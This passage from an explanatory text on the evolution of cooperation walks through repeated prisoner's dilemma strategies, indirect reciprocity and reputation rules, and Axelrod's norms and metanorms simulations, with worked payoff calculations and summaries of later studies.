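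In 1987 Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum also proved that no pure strategy, meaning one without random choices, is evolutionarily stable in the repeated prisoner's dilemma if the game is likely enough to continue, so there is no reason to expect one to dominate permanently. For example, tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, always cooperates with tit-for-tat and earns the same. But the two strategies do differ when a few players use suspicious tit-for-tat, which is tit-for-tat with a defection in the first round. Tit-for-tat retaliates and the two players then take turns defecting, while tit-for-two-tats ignores the defection and both players cooperate from the second round on. With *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and *w* = 0.9, tit-for-two-tats earns 17 points against suspicious tit-for-tat and tit-for-tat earns about 9, so tit-for-two-tats can spread. Once it is common,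 a player who defects in every other round can exploit it.

As long as everyone in a community cooperates, people who would retaliate against a cheat behave exactly like people who would not, so the proportion of each can drift unnoticed until a cheat arrives. Boyd showed in 1989 that mistakes can solve this problem, because they reveal how people respond to defection, and selection can then favour some responses over others.

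### What happens after a mistake

Suppose Ben means to help Ann in the second round but falls ill, and Ann sees only that he did not come. A player using win-stay, lose-shift repeats their last move if the other player helped and changes it if the other did not. The table shows how the two farmers act if both play tit-for-tat, and if both play win-stay, lose-shift.

| Round | Ann, tit-for-tat | Ben, tit-for-tat | Ann, win-stay, lose-shift | Ben, win-stay, lose-shift |
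|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| 2 | Helps | Fails to help | Helps | Fails to help |
| 3 | Refuses | Helps | Refuses | Refuses |
| 4 | Helps | Refuses | Helps | Helps |
| 5 | Refuses | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| 6 | Helps | Refuses | Helps | Helps |

Under tit-for-tat, Ann refuses in round 3 because Ben didn't help her in round 2, while Ben helps because she helped him. In round 4 they swap roles, and they keep alternating until the next mistake, which is as likely to make both refuse as to restore cooperation. Over a very long match with rare errors, they average 1 point a round instead of 2, the same as if they decided whether to help by tossing coins.

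Under win-stay, lose-shift, Ann gets −1 in round 2 and switches to refusing help. Ben gets 3 for refusing, so he refuses again. In round 3 both get nothing, so both switch, and they help each other again in round 4.

Tit-for-tat's weakness was already visible in the first tournament. Johann Joss entered a version of it that occasionally defected after the other player had cooperated. Against this program, tit-for-tat averaged 225 points and Joss's program 230, hardly more than the 200 each would have earned if both had always defected. When Knight and colleagues reran the second tournament with a 1% chance of error in each move, cooperation fell from 75% to 65% of moves. Borufsen's program finished only tenth in the rerun, but still ahead of tit-for-tat.

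### Four probabilities and how much to forgive

A player who remembers only the last round might remember any of four outcomes. His strategy can then consist of four numbers, each giving his chance of helping after one of those outcomes.

| Strategy | Both helped | Only the other refused | Only he refused | Both refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grim | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
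| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (*b* = 3, *c* = 1) | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Nowak and Sigmund introduced generous tit-for-tat in 1992. It always returns help, and it sometimes helps a player who has just refused. The probability of forgiveness, *g*, must be high enough to end feuds quickly but low enough not to encourage cheating. A player who refuses once saves *c*. In the next round his partner helps him with probability *g* instead of certainty, so he loses (1 − *g*)*b* on average. If another round is almost certain, refusing gains him nothing as long as (1 − *g*)*b* is at least *c*, so *g* can be at most 1 − *c*/*b*.

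With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, Ann can forgive at most two refusals in three, because a one-third chance of losing 3 points cancels Ben's saving of 1. At that rate, Ben's illness leads to an average of only half a retaliation before the two farmers are helping each other again. If *w* is 0.9, future help is worth less and Ann can forgive only 63% of refusals.

For the full prisoner's dilemma, Nowak and Sigmund's formula takes the smaller of two limits:

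*g* = the smaller of 1 − (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *S*) and (*R* − *P*)/(*T* − *P*)

Here *T* is the temptation, *R* the reward, *P* the punishment and *S* the sucker's payoff. Axelrod's payoffs give 1 − 2/3 = 1/3 for the first expression and 2/4 = 1/2 for the second, so the right amount of forgiveness is one-third. Nowak and Sigmund's simulations began with a random mixture of strategies. Defectors spread first because there were many players to exploit. Strategies close to tit-for-tat then grew from very small numbers and displaced the defectors, and generous tit-for-tat later displaced them.

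The tournaments of Glynatsi and colleagues partly support this idea. Their winners tended to cooperate about half the time after rounds in which only the other player defected. Yet across all 195 strategies, those that cooperated more often after such rounds ranked lower on average. Generosity seems to have helped only in moderation and mainly when there were errors to forgive.

In 1993 Nowak and Sigmund allowed all four probabilities to evolve, and win-stay, lose-shift did better in the long run than tit-for-tat. It recovers from mistakes and also exploits unconditional helpers. If a player using it accidentally refuses to help one of them, the helper doesn't retaliate, so the player keeps refusing. This prevents unconditional helpers from becoming common and leaving the population open to defectors.

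Win-stay, lose-shift needs a higher *w* than tit-for-tat does to be stable. A player who defects against it gets *b*, then nothing in the next round, and then cooperation resumes. Cooperating would have earned him *b* − *c* in both rounds. Defecting therefore does not pay if *b* is less than (*b* − *c*)(1 + *w*), which requires *w* to be greater than *c*/(*b* − *c*). With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, the threshold is 1/2, compared with 1/3 for tit-for-tat. If the benefit is not more than twice the cost, no value of *w* is high enough. Under Axelrod's payoffs, win-stay, lose-shift is just short of stable, because a defector earns 5 and then 1, the same total as cooperating twice, but gets the larger amount first.

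Win-stay, lose-shift does badly against people who always defect, because it cooperates with them every second round, whereas tit-for-tat does so only once. Tit-for-tat is better at establishing cooperation among defectors, while win-stay, lose-shift is better at maintaining it once defectors are rare.

### Extortion and generosity

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson found strategies that nobody had suspected in a game that people had studied for sixty years. With the right four probabilities, one player can fix a relationship between the two players' long-run payoffs, whatever the other player does. Suppose Ann wants to earn twice as much as Ben in a very long match with *b* = 3 and *c* = 1. She can choose her probabilities like this:

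| Last round | Ann's payoff minus twice Ben's | One-tenth of that | Did Ann help? (1 = yes) | Her chance of helping next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both helped | −2 | −0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Only Ben refused | −7 | −0.7 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Only Ann refused | 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both refused | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ann's chance of helping next is the sum of the two columns before it. Over a long match, her rate of helping cannot keep rising or falling, so the changes from one round to the next must average zero. On average, each change is one-tenth of the difference between her payoff and twice Ben's, so that difference must also average zero, which means Ann earns twice as much as Ben on average.

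If Ben always helps his partner, he averages 1.14 points a round and she averages 2.29. He can punish her by refusing to help, but then he earns less himself. If he only tries to increase his own payoff, he will end up helping her every time. Press and Dyson called her strategy extortion.

Extortion works less well in a population, because extortioners also meet each other. Each cannot earn twice as much as the other unless both earn nothing. There is a generous counterpart, with probabilities of 1, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.2, whose user accepts twice as large a shortfall as the other player whenever they earn less than the 2 points of full cooperation. The same kind of calculation gives these average payoffs per round:

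| Player | Against an extortioner | Against a generous player |
|---|---|---|
| Extortioner | 0 | 1.33 |
| Generous player | 0.67 | 2 |

An extortioner earns more than a generous player when the two meet, but in a large population, generosity can both invade extortion and resist invasion by it. A generous newcomer among extortioners earns 0.67, while the extortioners earn nothing from each other. An extortionate newcomer among generous players earns 1.33, while the generous players earn 2 from each other. In small populations, the result depends on the number of players. A lone extortioner earns more than a single generous player, the same on average as each of two generous players, and less than each of three or more.

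Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin reached a similar conclusion for a wider range of strategies in 2013, finding that generous ones prevail in large evolving populations. Knight and colleagues added the entries from an earlier tournament by Stewart and Plotkin to those from Axelrod's second tournament. A generous strategy of the Press and Dyson type came first, followed by Borufsen's program, generous tit-for-tat and tit-for-tat.

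Glynatsi and colleagues suggest that simple extortioners fail because they treat every opponent alike and cannot return to cooperation when they meet a strong one. A more flexible player might avoid this problem. In *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2024), Knight, Harper and colleagues conclude that cooperation can evolve only if players resist extortion, but that strong players who exploit weak ones can still cooperate with each other. A population that is highly cooperative on average may therefore still contain people whom others routinely exploit.

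### Working out what the other player values

All the strategies so far react only to moves, whereas people also consider why someone acted. If Ann doesn't help Ben, it matters whether she is selfish, failed by accident, or is retaliating for something he did. In *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025) built a simulated player, the Bayesian Reciprocator, designed to distinguish these cases.

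This player adds the other player's payoff to his own, but first multiplies hers by his degree of belief that she is a Bayesian Reciprocator too. If Ben can give Ann 3 points by giving up 1 of his own, he helps if three times his belief is more than 1. His belief must therefore be greater than 1/3, which is *c*/*b* again. He starts with a belief of 1/2, so he begins by helping. After each move he revises his belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence.

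Suppose Ben thinks there is a 1/2 chance that Ann is a Bayesian Reciprocator like him, a 1/4 chance that she is selfish, and a 1/4 chance that she is unconditionally altruistic, and mistakes happen 2.5% of the time. If Ann refuses to help at her first opportunity, when he has done nothing wrong, his belief that she is like him drops below 5% and he stops helping. If he had refused her first, his belief would instead rise to about two-thirds, because a Bayesian Reciprocator would have refused too. If she has helped him once before an unprovoked refusal, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and his belief returns to 1/2, so he goes on helping, whereas tit-for-tat would retaliate.

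Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the model in populations of ten. In one set of simulations, every decision had different options, costs and benefits, so fixed rules such as tit-for-tat could not be applied. Selfish players won when a pair interacted fewer than three times, and Bayesian Reciprocators were the most common type with three or more interactions. With nine interactions, Bayesian Reciprocators prevailed as long as fewer than 30% of actions went wrong. In the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, they competed with tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat, win-stay-lose-shift and extortioners, among others. They were the most common type under nearly all the conditions tested, and they sustained cooperation at error rates and benefit-to-cost ratios where defectors would otherwise have taken over.

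The comparison somewhat favors the Bayesian Reciprocator, because his initial beliefs include every type of player in the simulation and he only has to work out which one he is facing. Changing the initial weight on his own type made little difference to the results, but that does not show how he would cope with a player whose motives he had not considered. He also assumes that everyone who saw an action saw the same thing. In simulations where players met only once and relied on watching each other's dealings with third parties, selfish players took over when about 7.5% of observations were wrong, although cooperation survived much higher rates of mistaken actions.

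## How can good behaviour be repaid by third parties?

Ben has a reason to help Ann with her hay because she will still be his neighbour next month. Suppose a stranger's cart breaks an axle outside his farm. By helping, Ben would lose 1 point and the stranger would gain 3, but the chance that they will meet again is perhaps one in twenty. Direct reciprocity works only if that chance is above one in three, so Ben should leave the man on the road. The same problem arises in a large town, where people have many dealings in a year but few with the same partner.

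Ben might still gain by helping a stranger if his neighbours hear about it and become more willing to help him. The biologist Robert Trivers mentioned this possibility in 1971. Richard Alexander, another biologist, later named it indirect reciprocity and argued that moral systems grew out of it. Ben and the stranger never need to meet again, but other people have to know what Ben did.

### How much people must know

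In *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, Nowak (2006) derives how much people must know about each other's reputations for cooperation to evolve. His model population consists of defectors, who never help, and discriminators, who help everyone except those they know to be defectors. The chance of knowing another person's reputation is *q*, and when two people meet, each can help the other.

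Two discriminators earn *b* − *c* each. A defector who meets a discriminator receives *b* only if the discriminator has not heard about him, so he earns *b*(1 − *q*) on average. A rare defector among discriminators therefore does worse than they do if

*b* − *c* > *b*(1 − *q*)

This simplifies to *qb* > *c*, or *q* > *c*/*b*. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, the threshold is 1/3:

| Chance of knowing a reputation | Discriminator with a discriminator | Defector with a discriminator |
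|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 2.4 |
| 1/3 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.3 |

Apart from a constant factor, these are the payoffs of direct reciprocity with *q* in place of *w*, so discriminators have the same difficulty getting started as reciprocators.

The derivation assumes that reputations are either good or bad, that what people know is always correct, and that a discriminator who turns away a defector keeps a good reputation. Nowak acknowledged that nobody had yet exactly analysed the realistic case, in which reputations come in degrees and people disagree about them. The rule is best read as a minimum requirement for indirect reciprocity, which can still fail when the requirement is met.

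People also need time to learn who defects. *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998) presents an earlier model in which people judge each other by what they did at their last opportunity to help, and everyone is equally likely to be the donor or the recipient in a round. Discrimination is stable in this model only if the average number of rounds also exceeds (*bq* + *c*)/(*bq* − *c*). With the same costs and benefits, this means more than five rounds if people know half of all reputations, and more than two if they know all of them.

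### Image scoring and its flaw

Nowak and Sigmund modelled reputation with a system they called image scoring. Everyone starts life with a score of 0, gains a point for each act of help and loses one for each refusal. A strategy is a number *k*, and a person helps only recipients whose score is at least *k*. Someone with *k* = −5 helps practically everybody, and someone with *k* = 6 helps nobody.

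Nowak and Sigmund simulated 100 players who had an average of 2.5 interactions each per generation and left offspring in proportion to their payoffs. The benefit of help was ten times its cost. After 166 generations, every player had *k* = 0, the most demanding strategy that still helps newcomers. When they added occasional mutations, the population cycled endlessly. Discriminators displaced defectors, unconditional helpers then spread by chance because there were no defectors left to discriminate against, and defectors returned to exploit them.

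Everyone in these simulations knew every player's score. In another set, about ten onlookers saw each interaction. Cooperative strategies made up 90% of the population on average in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100. Their share fell because, in a larger group, the same number of onlookers is a smaller fraction of the people a player may later need help from.

Image scoring also has a flaw that better information does not fix. Suppose Carl, who never helps anyone, asks Ben for help. Refusing saves Ben 1 point, but it goes on his record like any other refusal. If the neighbours judge him by his last act, he can expect to need help about once before his next chance to restore his reputation. A neighbour who knows of the refusal will then turn him away, so he loses 3*q* points on average. Ben therefore does better to help Carl whenever 3*q* is greater than 1, that is,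 when *q* exceeds *c*/*b*. This is the same condition that makes a good reputation worth having, so whenever reputation matters enough to sustain helping, it also rewards helping cheats.

If everyone reasons like Ben, cheats go unpunished. But if Ben refuses Carl on principle, Ann may refuse Ben, and the next person may refuse Ann, although none of them has done anything most people would call wrong. Nowak and Sigmund noticed this problem themselves, and later theorists found that it matters most when people make mistakes. According to *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* (2026), image scoring cannot keep cooperation stable if people sometimes fail to give help they meant to give.

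### Standing and the leading eight

In 1986, the economist Robert Sugden had already described a rule without this flaw. Everyone begins in good standing and loses it only by refusing to help someone else in good standing. Ben can then refuse to help Carl without losing his own good standing.

Image scoring and standing are both assessment rules, by which observers decide whether an action earns a good or a bad reputation. Smit and Santos (2024), in *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, set out four well-known ones, which differ only in their treatment of people who deal with someone bad:

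| Rule | Helps a good person | Refuses a good person | Helps a bad person | Refuses a bad person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |

In 2004, Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched systematically for rules that can sustain cooperation. They let an observer consider the donor's previous reputation as well as the recipient's. Each reputation is either good or bad, and the donor either helps or refuses, so there are eight possible situations. An assessment rule assigns the donor a good or bad reputation in each, which gives 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. An action rule determines whether a donor helps, given his own reputation and the recipient's. That makes four situations and 2⁴ = 16 action rules, so there are 256 × 16 = 4,096 ways to combine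 the two kinds of rule.

Ohtsuki and Iwasa looked for combinations under which a whole population cooperates and no one gains by acting differently, even with occasional errors. Eight met this test and became known as the leading eight. They agree on five of the eight situations. Anyone who helps a good person is judged good, so a bad person can redeem himself. Anyone who refuses to help a good person is judged bad. A good person who refuses to help a bad one stays good. The remaining three situations can be judged either way, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rules. Image scoring is not among them because it condemns justified refusals.

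An assessment rule is therefore a small moral code. Under stern judging, it is wrong to be kind to a wrongdoer, while under simple standing such kindness is acceptable but not required. People have long argued in religion and law about whether such kindness is wrong, and the search found stable cooperation under both kinds of rule. These codes are very crude, however, because they leave out how badly the recipient needed help and whether the donor could give it without hardship.

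The search also relied on the strong assumption that everyone in the population used the same assessment rule and agreed on everyone's reputation, so an invader could differ only in how it acted. The results show which moral codes can last once a community shares one, but not how the community came to share it.

### What people do in experiments

In *Cooperation through image scoring in humans* (2000), Claus Wedekind and Manfred Milinski tested whether people reward generosity towards others. Students in Switzerland played in groups of about ten. A donor could give up one or two francs, and the recipient received four. Players knew they would not meet the same person with the roles reversed, which ruled out direct repayment. Donors saw what the recipient had done earlier and gave more often to people who had been generous to others.

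This experiment could not show whether donors gave to reward a recipient's good record or to improve their own, because every donor had a public record. In 2009 Dirk Engelmann and Urs Fischbacher ran a similar game in which only half of the players had a public record at any time. Players without one still favoured recipients with a good record, so concern for their own reputation was not the only motive. But people helped substantially more when their choice would go on their public record. Players who discriminated also earned less than those who did not, as expected from the flaw in image scoring. The experiments are stronger evidence that people practise indirect reciprocity than that they benefit from it.

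People also judge by different rules. *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) reviews experiments in which some participants always helped, some never did, and others considered whom a person had refused to help. This variety is a problem for a theory in which the whole community shares one rule.

### When people disagree about reputations

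Suppose Dora helped a neighbour, but Ann misunderstood what she saw and thinks Dora refused. When Dora asks Ann for help, Ann refuses, believing this is right. Everyone else thinks Dora is good, so they now think Ann is bad. If someone then refuses to help Ann, the others will think this is fair, but Ann won't. *We both think you did wrong* (2023) describes how one disagreement can cause more, because two observers who disagree about one person may then judge another differently for refusing to help the first.

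Hilbe and colleagues simulated this process with populations of 50 in which each person kept a private list of who was good. People saw 90% of the interactions between others and misperceived 5% of the actions they observed. Help gave the recipient five times what the helper lost. Each of the leading eight rules competed against unconditional helpers and defectors, and people tended to copy those who earned more. The table shows the three verdicts on which the rules differ and the share of the time each rule prevailed.

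| Rule | Good person helps a bad one | Bad person helps a bad one | Bad person refuses a bad one | Share of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Good | Good | Bad | 30% |
| L2, consistent standing | Bad | Good | Bad | 89% |
| L3, simple standing | Good | Good | Good | 0.5% |
| L4 | Good | Bad | Good | 0.1% |
| L5 | Bad | Good | Good | 0.5% |
| L6, stern judging | Bad | Bad | Good | 0% |
| L7, staying | Good | Bad | Bad | 24% |
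| L8, judging | Bad | Bad | Bad | 50%, without cooperation |

The four rules that almost disappeared are those that approve when one bad person refuses to help another. Under them, defectors can regain a good reputation by refusing to help each other. When a third of the population were defectors, people using these rules regarded between 31% and 50% of them as good. People using L8 instead came to think that everyone was bad, so they behaved exactly like defectors.

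Only consistent standing clearly outlasted its competitors, and even then cooperation rarely exceeded 65%. A population using it always recovers from a single disagreement, but so slowly that new errors occur before it has finished.

How far a disagreement spreads depends on the rule. Under stern judging, changing an observer's view of the recipient reverses the observer's verdict on the donor, whether the donor helps or refuses. Every disagreement about a recipient therefore becomes a disagreement about the donor, and reputations end up no better than random. Under simple standing, this happens only when the donor refuses, because helping always counts as good. It never happens under image scoring, because the recipient's reputation is irrelevant. *Convergence of reputations under indirect reciprocity* (2024) notes that image scores therefore change in the same way whether assessment is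 public or private. To recognise a justified refusal, however, people have to consider whom the donor refused, and any disagreement about that person can then spread to the donor.

Simple standing may do better than the table suggests. *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity* (2023) cites a mathematical proof that simple standing can be evolutionarily stable when assessments are private and subject to error, while stern judging cannot. This is compatible with the simulations, because a rule can resist small invasions once it is common and still have almost no chance of spreading among defectors. In the simulations, populations that had become all defectors almost never returned to simple standing.

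### Gossip, finer scores and public records

Talking is the most obvious remedy. If Ann mentions Dora's refusal to her neighbours before acting on it, they can tell her that she is mistaken. Hilbe and colleagues point to experiments in which gossip changed people's beliefs and aligned their behaviour, even when everyone had seen the same event. They expect that rules that fail when opinions are private may sustain full cooperation when people discuss what they know.

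Mari Kawakatsu, Taylor Kessinger and Joshua Plotkin calculated how much gossip is needed to stabilise cooperation in *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation* (2024). In their model, people either compare opinions with random peers or consult a single source. Both methods lead people to agree about each other's reputations, and cooperation becomes stable above a minimum amount of gossip that depends on the assessment rule, the error rates, and the costs and benefits of cooperating. Biased gossip can raise or lower cooperation, depending on the direction and size of the bias.

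For cooperation, agreement about reputations matters more than accuracy. If the whole village wrongly believes that Dora refused to help, Dora suffers, but the damage doesn't spread to others because everyone regards refusals to help her as justified. She can also restore her reputation by helping someone good. If only Ann holds the false opinion, it does more harm to cooperation, although it is less unjust to Dora. Gossip must also travel far enough. Smit and Santos describe work by Kessinger and colleagues (2023) in which cooperation could collapse if information stayed within separate groups, depending on how often people dealt with outsiders.

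A second remedy is to make reputations less sensitive to single events. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, 2023) models people who use the leading eight rules but keep scores, for example from −5 to 5. An action judged good under the rule adds a point, one judged bad subtracts a point, and anyone with a score of at least 0 counts as good. If Ann gives Dora a score of 4 and then misperceives one of her actions as bad, the score drops to 3 and Ann still helps her. With this scoring, cooperation stayed well above 75% under four of the eight rules, even when people misperceived 10% of actions.

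This improvement is large, but finer scores also make it possible to cheat. A person with a score of 5 can refuse to help five good people in a row and still count as good, then stay good by helping every second time. People in Schmid and colleagues' model could not exploit this, because their decisions depended only on whether they counted as good or bad. Nowak and Sigmund's 1998 model did allow strategies that stop helping once a person's own image score is high enough. Such strategies did well, and people helped in only 55% of interactions. Schmid and colleagues also assume that everyone uses the same scale and threshold, so their solution still requires some agreement.

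The third remedy is a public institution that assigns reputations, such as a court, a guild or a credit bureau. In one sense this must work, because it recreates the conditions under which Ohtsuki and Iwasa found their eight rules. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* (2021) describes their model as having a central authority that notes what everyone does and gives each person a good or bad reputation. Because the model assumes this authority exists, it cannot explain why people would pay for one or what would keep it honest.

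Publishing a record also doesn't guarantee that people will agree about it. Hilbe and colleagues note that users of online platforms can all see the same information and still weigh it differently. Two people who read that Ben refused to help Carl will disagree about Ben if they disagree about Carl. To settle such disagreements, an institution has to issue a judgment that people accept, which gives whoever controls the institution considerable power over who receives help.

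Such judgments can be unfair even when everyone accepts them. Smit and Santos study populations split into a majority and a minority, where reputations are public and the rules may judge dealings within a group differently from dealings between groups. Some of these rules sustain cooperation that benefits one group more than the other. Smit and Santos also find that if the majority refuses to help, the minority cannot sustain cooperation even among its own members, whereas a majority can keep cooperating when the minority does not.

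## How does punishment turn a habit into a norm?

Suppose twenty farmers, including Ann and Ben, share a meadow and usually graze one cow each. If Ben grazes a second cow, he gains 3 points and each of the other nineteen loses 1. Ann could retaliate by adding a cow too, but that would also hurt eighteen neighbours who did nothing wrong, and they might take her for another cheat. She needs a penalty that falls only on Ben, such as a public scolding. By Axelrod's definition, grazing one cow changes from a habit to a norm when the farmers often punish those who graze two.

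Axelrod (2006), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms*, recalled that he had always known that two-player games leave out much of how societies cooperate. He tried to model groups with his 1986 norms game, which has the same payoffs as the meadow.

### The norms game

Each of the 20 players has two traits. Boldness is how much risk of being seen a player will accept, and vengefulness is the chance that he punishes an offence he sees. Both range from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/7, and the computer sets their starting values at random.

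In every round, each player has one opportunity to defect. The computer draws a new number *S* between 0 and 1 each time, which is the chance that any given player will see him defect. The player knows *S* and defects if his boldness is greater than *S*. If he defects, he gains 3 points and every other player loses 1. Anyone who sees the defection may punish him, in which case he loses 9 points and the punisher loses 2.

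After four rounds, players who scored at least one standard deviation above the average leave two offspring, those who scored at least one below it leave none, and the rest leave one. The offspring can also stand for people who copy a successful neighbour. The computer stores each trait as three binary digits, and each digit has a 1% chance of flipping when a player reproduces. Each new generation starts with scores of zero. Axelrod ran the game five times, for 100 generations each.

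Punishment strongly deters defection when people use it. If average vengefulness is 1/2 and the chance of being seen, *S*, is 0.3, an average of about 5.7 other players see Ben's second cow and 2.85 of them punish him. He gains 3 points from the cow and loses about 26 to punishment. With the same vengefulness, he would gain from defecting only if *S* were below about 0.035.

Players have a reason not to punish. Ann loses 2 points by scolding Ben, while all the farmers benefit if he stops. If someone else scolds him, she gets the same benefit without losing points. Obeying a norm but leaving others to punish offenders is called second-order free riding. Players who never punish outscore those who do, so vengefulness declines. Once it is low enough, bold players outscore everyone else.

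Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues (2010), in *An Analysis of Norm Emergence in Axelrod's Model*, describe how Axelrod's five runs ended. Two had high boldness and almost no vengefulness, two had little of either, and only one had a partly established norm. In the two runs with little boldness or vengefulness, a single bold mutant could have spread unpunished. Axelrod concluded that the norm would usually collapse.

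### Punishing those who do not punish

Axelrod then added a metanorm, a norm of punishing those who fail to punish a breach. If Ann sees Ben's second cow and does nothing, each of the other eighteen farmers has the same chance *S* of noticing her failure. Anyone who notices may punish her, with the same probability as before. The losses are also the same, 9 points for Ann and 2 for the punisher.

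The effect on incentives can be calculated for one player. Suppose everyone has boldness 2/7 and vengefulness 4/7, and Ben considers never punishing anyone. His average points per round would be:

| | Ben punishes like the others | Ben never punishes |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from his own offences | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Punishment for them | −3.99 | −3.99 |
| Harm from others' offences | −5.43 | −5.43 |
| Cost of punishing offenders | −0.89 | 0 |
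| Total in the norms game | −9.45 | −8.56 |
| Punishment for failing to punish | −5.86 | −13.67 |
| Cost of punishing others' failures | −1.30 | 0 |
| Total in the metanorms game | −16.61 | −22.23 |

Ben offends in 2/7 of rounds, and *S* averages 1/7 in those rounds. His expected punishment is therefore 2/7 × 1/7 × 19 × 4/7 × 9, or 3.99 points. The other entries are calculated the same way, except that punishing a failure to punish requires two sightings, so it depends on *S*².

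Ben gains 0.89 points a round by giving up punishment in the norms game, but loses 5.62 by doing so in the metanorms game. Vengefulness therefore spreads in the metanorms game, boldness falls because offenders are punished so often, and most of the losses in the table disappear. The norm became established in all five of Axelrod's runs of this game.

In Axelrod's model, one trait governs both the punishment of offenders and the punishment of those who ignore offences, so a player cannot be harsh on the first group while sparing the second. This assumption avoids an endless regress in which each level of punishment needs another to enforce it. Axelrod thought the link was essential, since without it people might first stop punishing those who ignore offences and later stop punishing offenders.

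Prietula and Conway (2009), in *The evolution of metanorms*, tested Axelrod's view by letting the tendency to punish defectors and the tendency to punish non-punishers evolve separately. They ran 100 simulations per condition, with more generations than Axelrod had used. Their results mostly supported his metanorms game, but the norm against defection did better when the tendencies were separate. They also simulated a strong group and a weak group, with defectors harming only members of the other group. In that simulation, a real norm emerged only when the tendencies were separate.

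Prietula and Conway mention that metanorms may be rare outside small, close-knit communities. They quote the sociologist James Coleman's example of bankers in the City of London, who would have to refuse to do business with anyone who broke their code of ethics and with anyone who did business with the offender. Coleman thought such a system would be hard to maintain unless the community was very close and its members had similar interests.

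### What happens in longer runs

Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt Axelrod's norms and metanorms games and ran each 1,000 times for up to a million generations. In the norms game, the norm almost always collapsed, as Axelrod had expected. The metanorms game matched his description after 100 generations, but the norm later collapsed in most runs, nearly 70% according to Mahmoud and colleagues.

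The norm is in danger when it works so well that boldness becomes very low. Players then offend only when *S* is tiny, and hardly anyone notices a failure to punish. If everyone else has boldness *B* and always punishes, Ben loses *B*² points per round for each potential offender by punishing, but avoids losing 54*B*³. He gains from punishing only if *B* is greater than 1/54. Galan and Izquierdo calculate that a population that keeps the norm settles at a boldness of 4/169, or about 1/42, not far above that threshold.

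If boldness drops a little further, players who never punish do better, so vengefulness declines and bold players return. When offences stop altogether, everyone has the same score and vengefulness drifts by chance. The readiness to retaliate drifts in the same way in a population of reciprocators who never meet a cheat.

A larger temptation to defect therefore makes the norm more secure. When Galan and Izquierdo raised the gain for defecting from 3 to 10, the norm held in almost all runs, because defections were common enough to expose the people who ignored them.

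Other changes reversed Axelrod's result. In his version, a player can gain at most 3 points from defecting in a round, but can lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish. Galan and Izquierdo thought this unrealistic, since people who complain to a latecomer rarely complain to colleagues who said nothing to him. When they divided both the penalty for failing to punish and the points lost by imposing it by ten, the norm soon collapsed. It also collapsed sooner with a mutation rate of 0.1%. When the computer chose each parent by comparing two random players, the norm was almost certain to collapse in the long run.

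Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the long experiment and found collapse in only 128 of 1,000 runs. The difference came from how the programs handled ties, which Axelrod's rules leave unclear. When all players had the same score, Galan and Izquierdo copied each player twice and deleted half the copies at random, while Mahmoud and colleagues copied each player once. In one example, random deletion lowered average vengefulness from 0.71 to 0.55 in a single generation, even though no player committed an offence.

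The effect of mutation was also less regular than Galan and Izquierdo's runs suggested. In sets of ten runs, Mahmoud and colleagues found that collapse was most common at a mutation rate of about 0.5%, where it occurred in 80% of runs, and never occurred at 0.01%. With no mutation, some populations remained both bold and vengeful. *Axelrod's metanorms models* explains that mutation can turn any population into any other, so the starting point eventually stops mattering, whereas without mutation a population that has become uniform never changes.

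Galan and Izquierdo note that the model does not specify how long a generation is, so whether a million generations is relevant to a real village depends on how often people reconsider their behaviour. If farmers do so every week, 100 generations take about two years and a million take about 19,000. Two years is too short to show that a norm lasts, but few social conditions stay fixed for 19,000 years.

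Both teams' long runs confirm that costly punishment declines when nobody has a reason to provide it. Metanorms can probably supply a reason, provided that offences are frequent and visible enough for people to notice who ignores them. Metanorms also prevent defection in populations that start from favourable conditions, as Axelrod suggested, but only for a time, and how long depends on arbitrary details such as how ties are treated. In *The Evolution of Norms*, Bendor and Swistak (2001) argued mathematically that stable behaviour requires norms under which people punish offences against third parties.

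Mahmoud and colleagues returned to the model in *Establishing norms with metanorms in distributed computational systems* (2015), where they objected that Axelrod's players know too much. They can copy strategies that real people would keep private, and they can punish Ann for ignoring an offence they did not see themselves. The 2015 model replaced copying with individual learning and let players punish someone for ignoring an offence only if they had seen that offence themselves. If they also have chance *S* of seeing it, the table's penalty for never punishing falls from 13.67 points to 2.93. Ben would still do better to punish, but only by about half a point.

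### Punishment can enforce almost any rule

In *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups* (1992), Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson studied "moralistic" strategies, whose users follow a rule, punish those who break it and punish those who fail to punish. Such a strategy can be evolutionarily stable once it is common, whether or not the rule benefits anyone.

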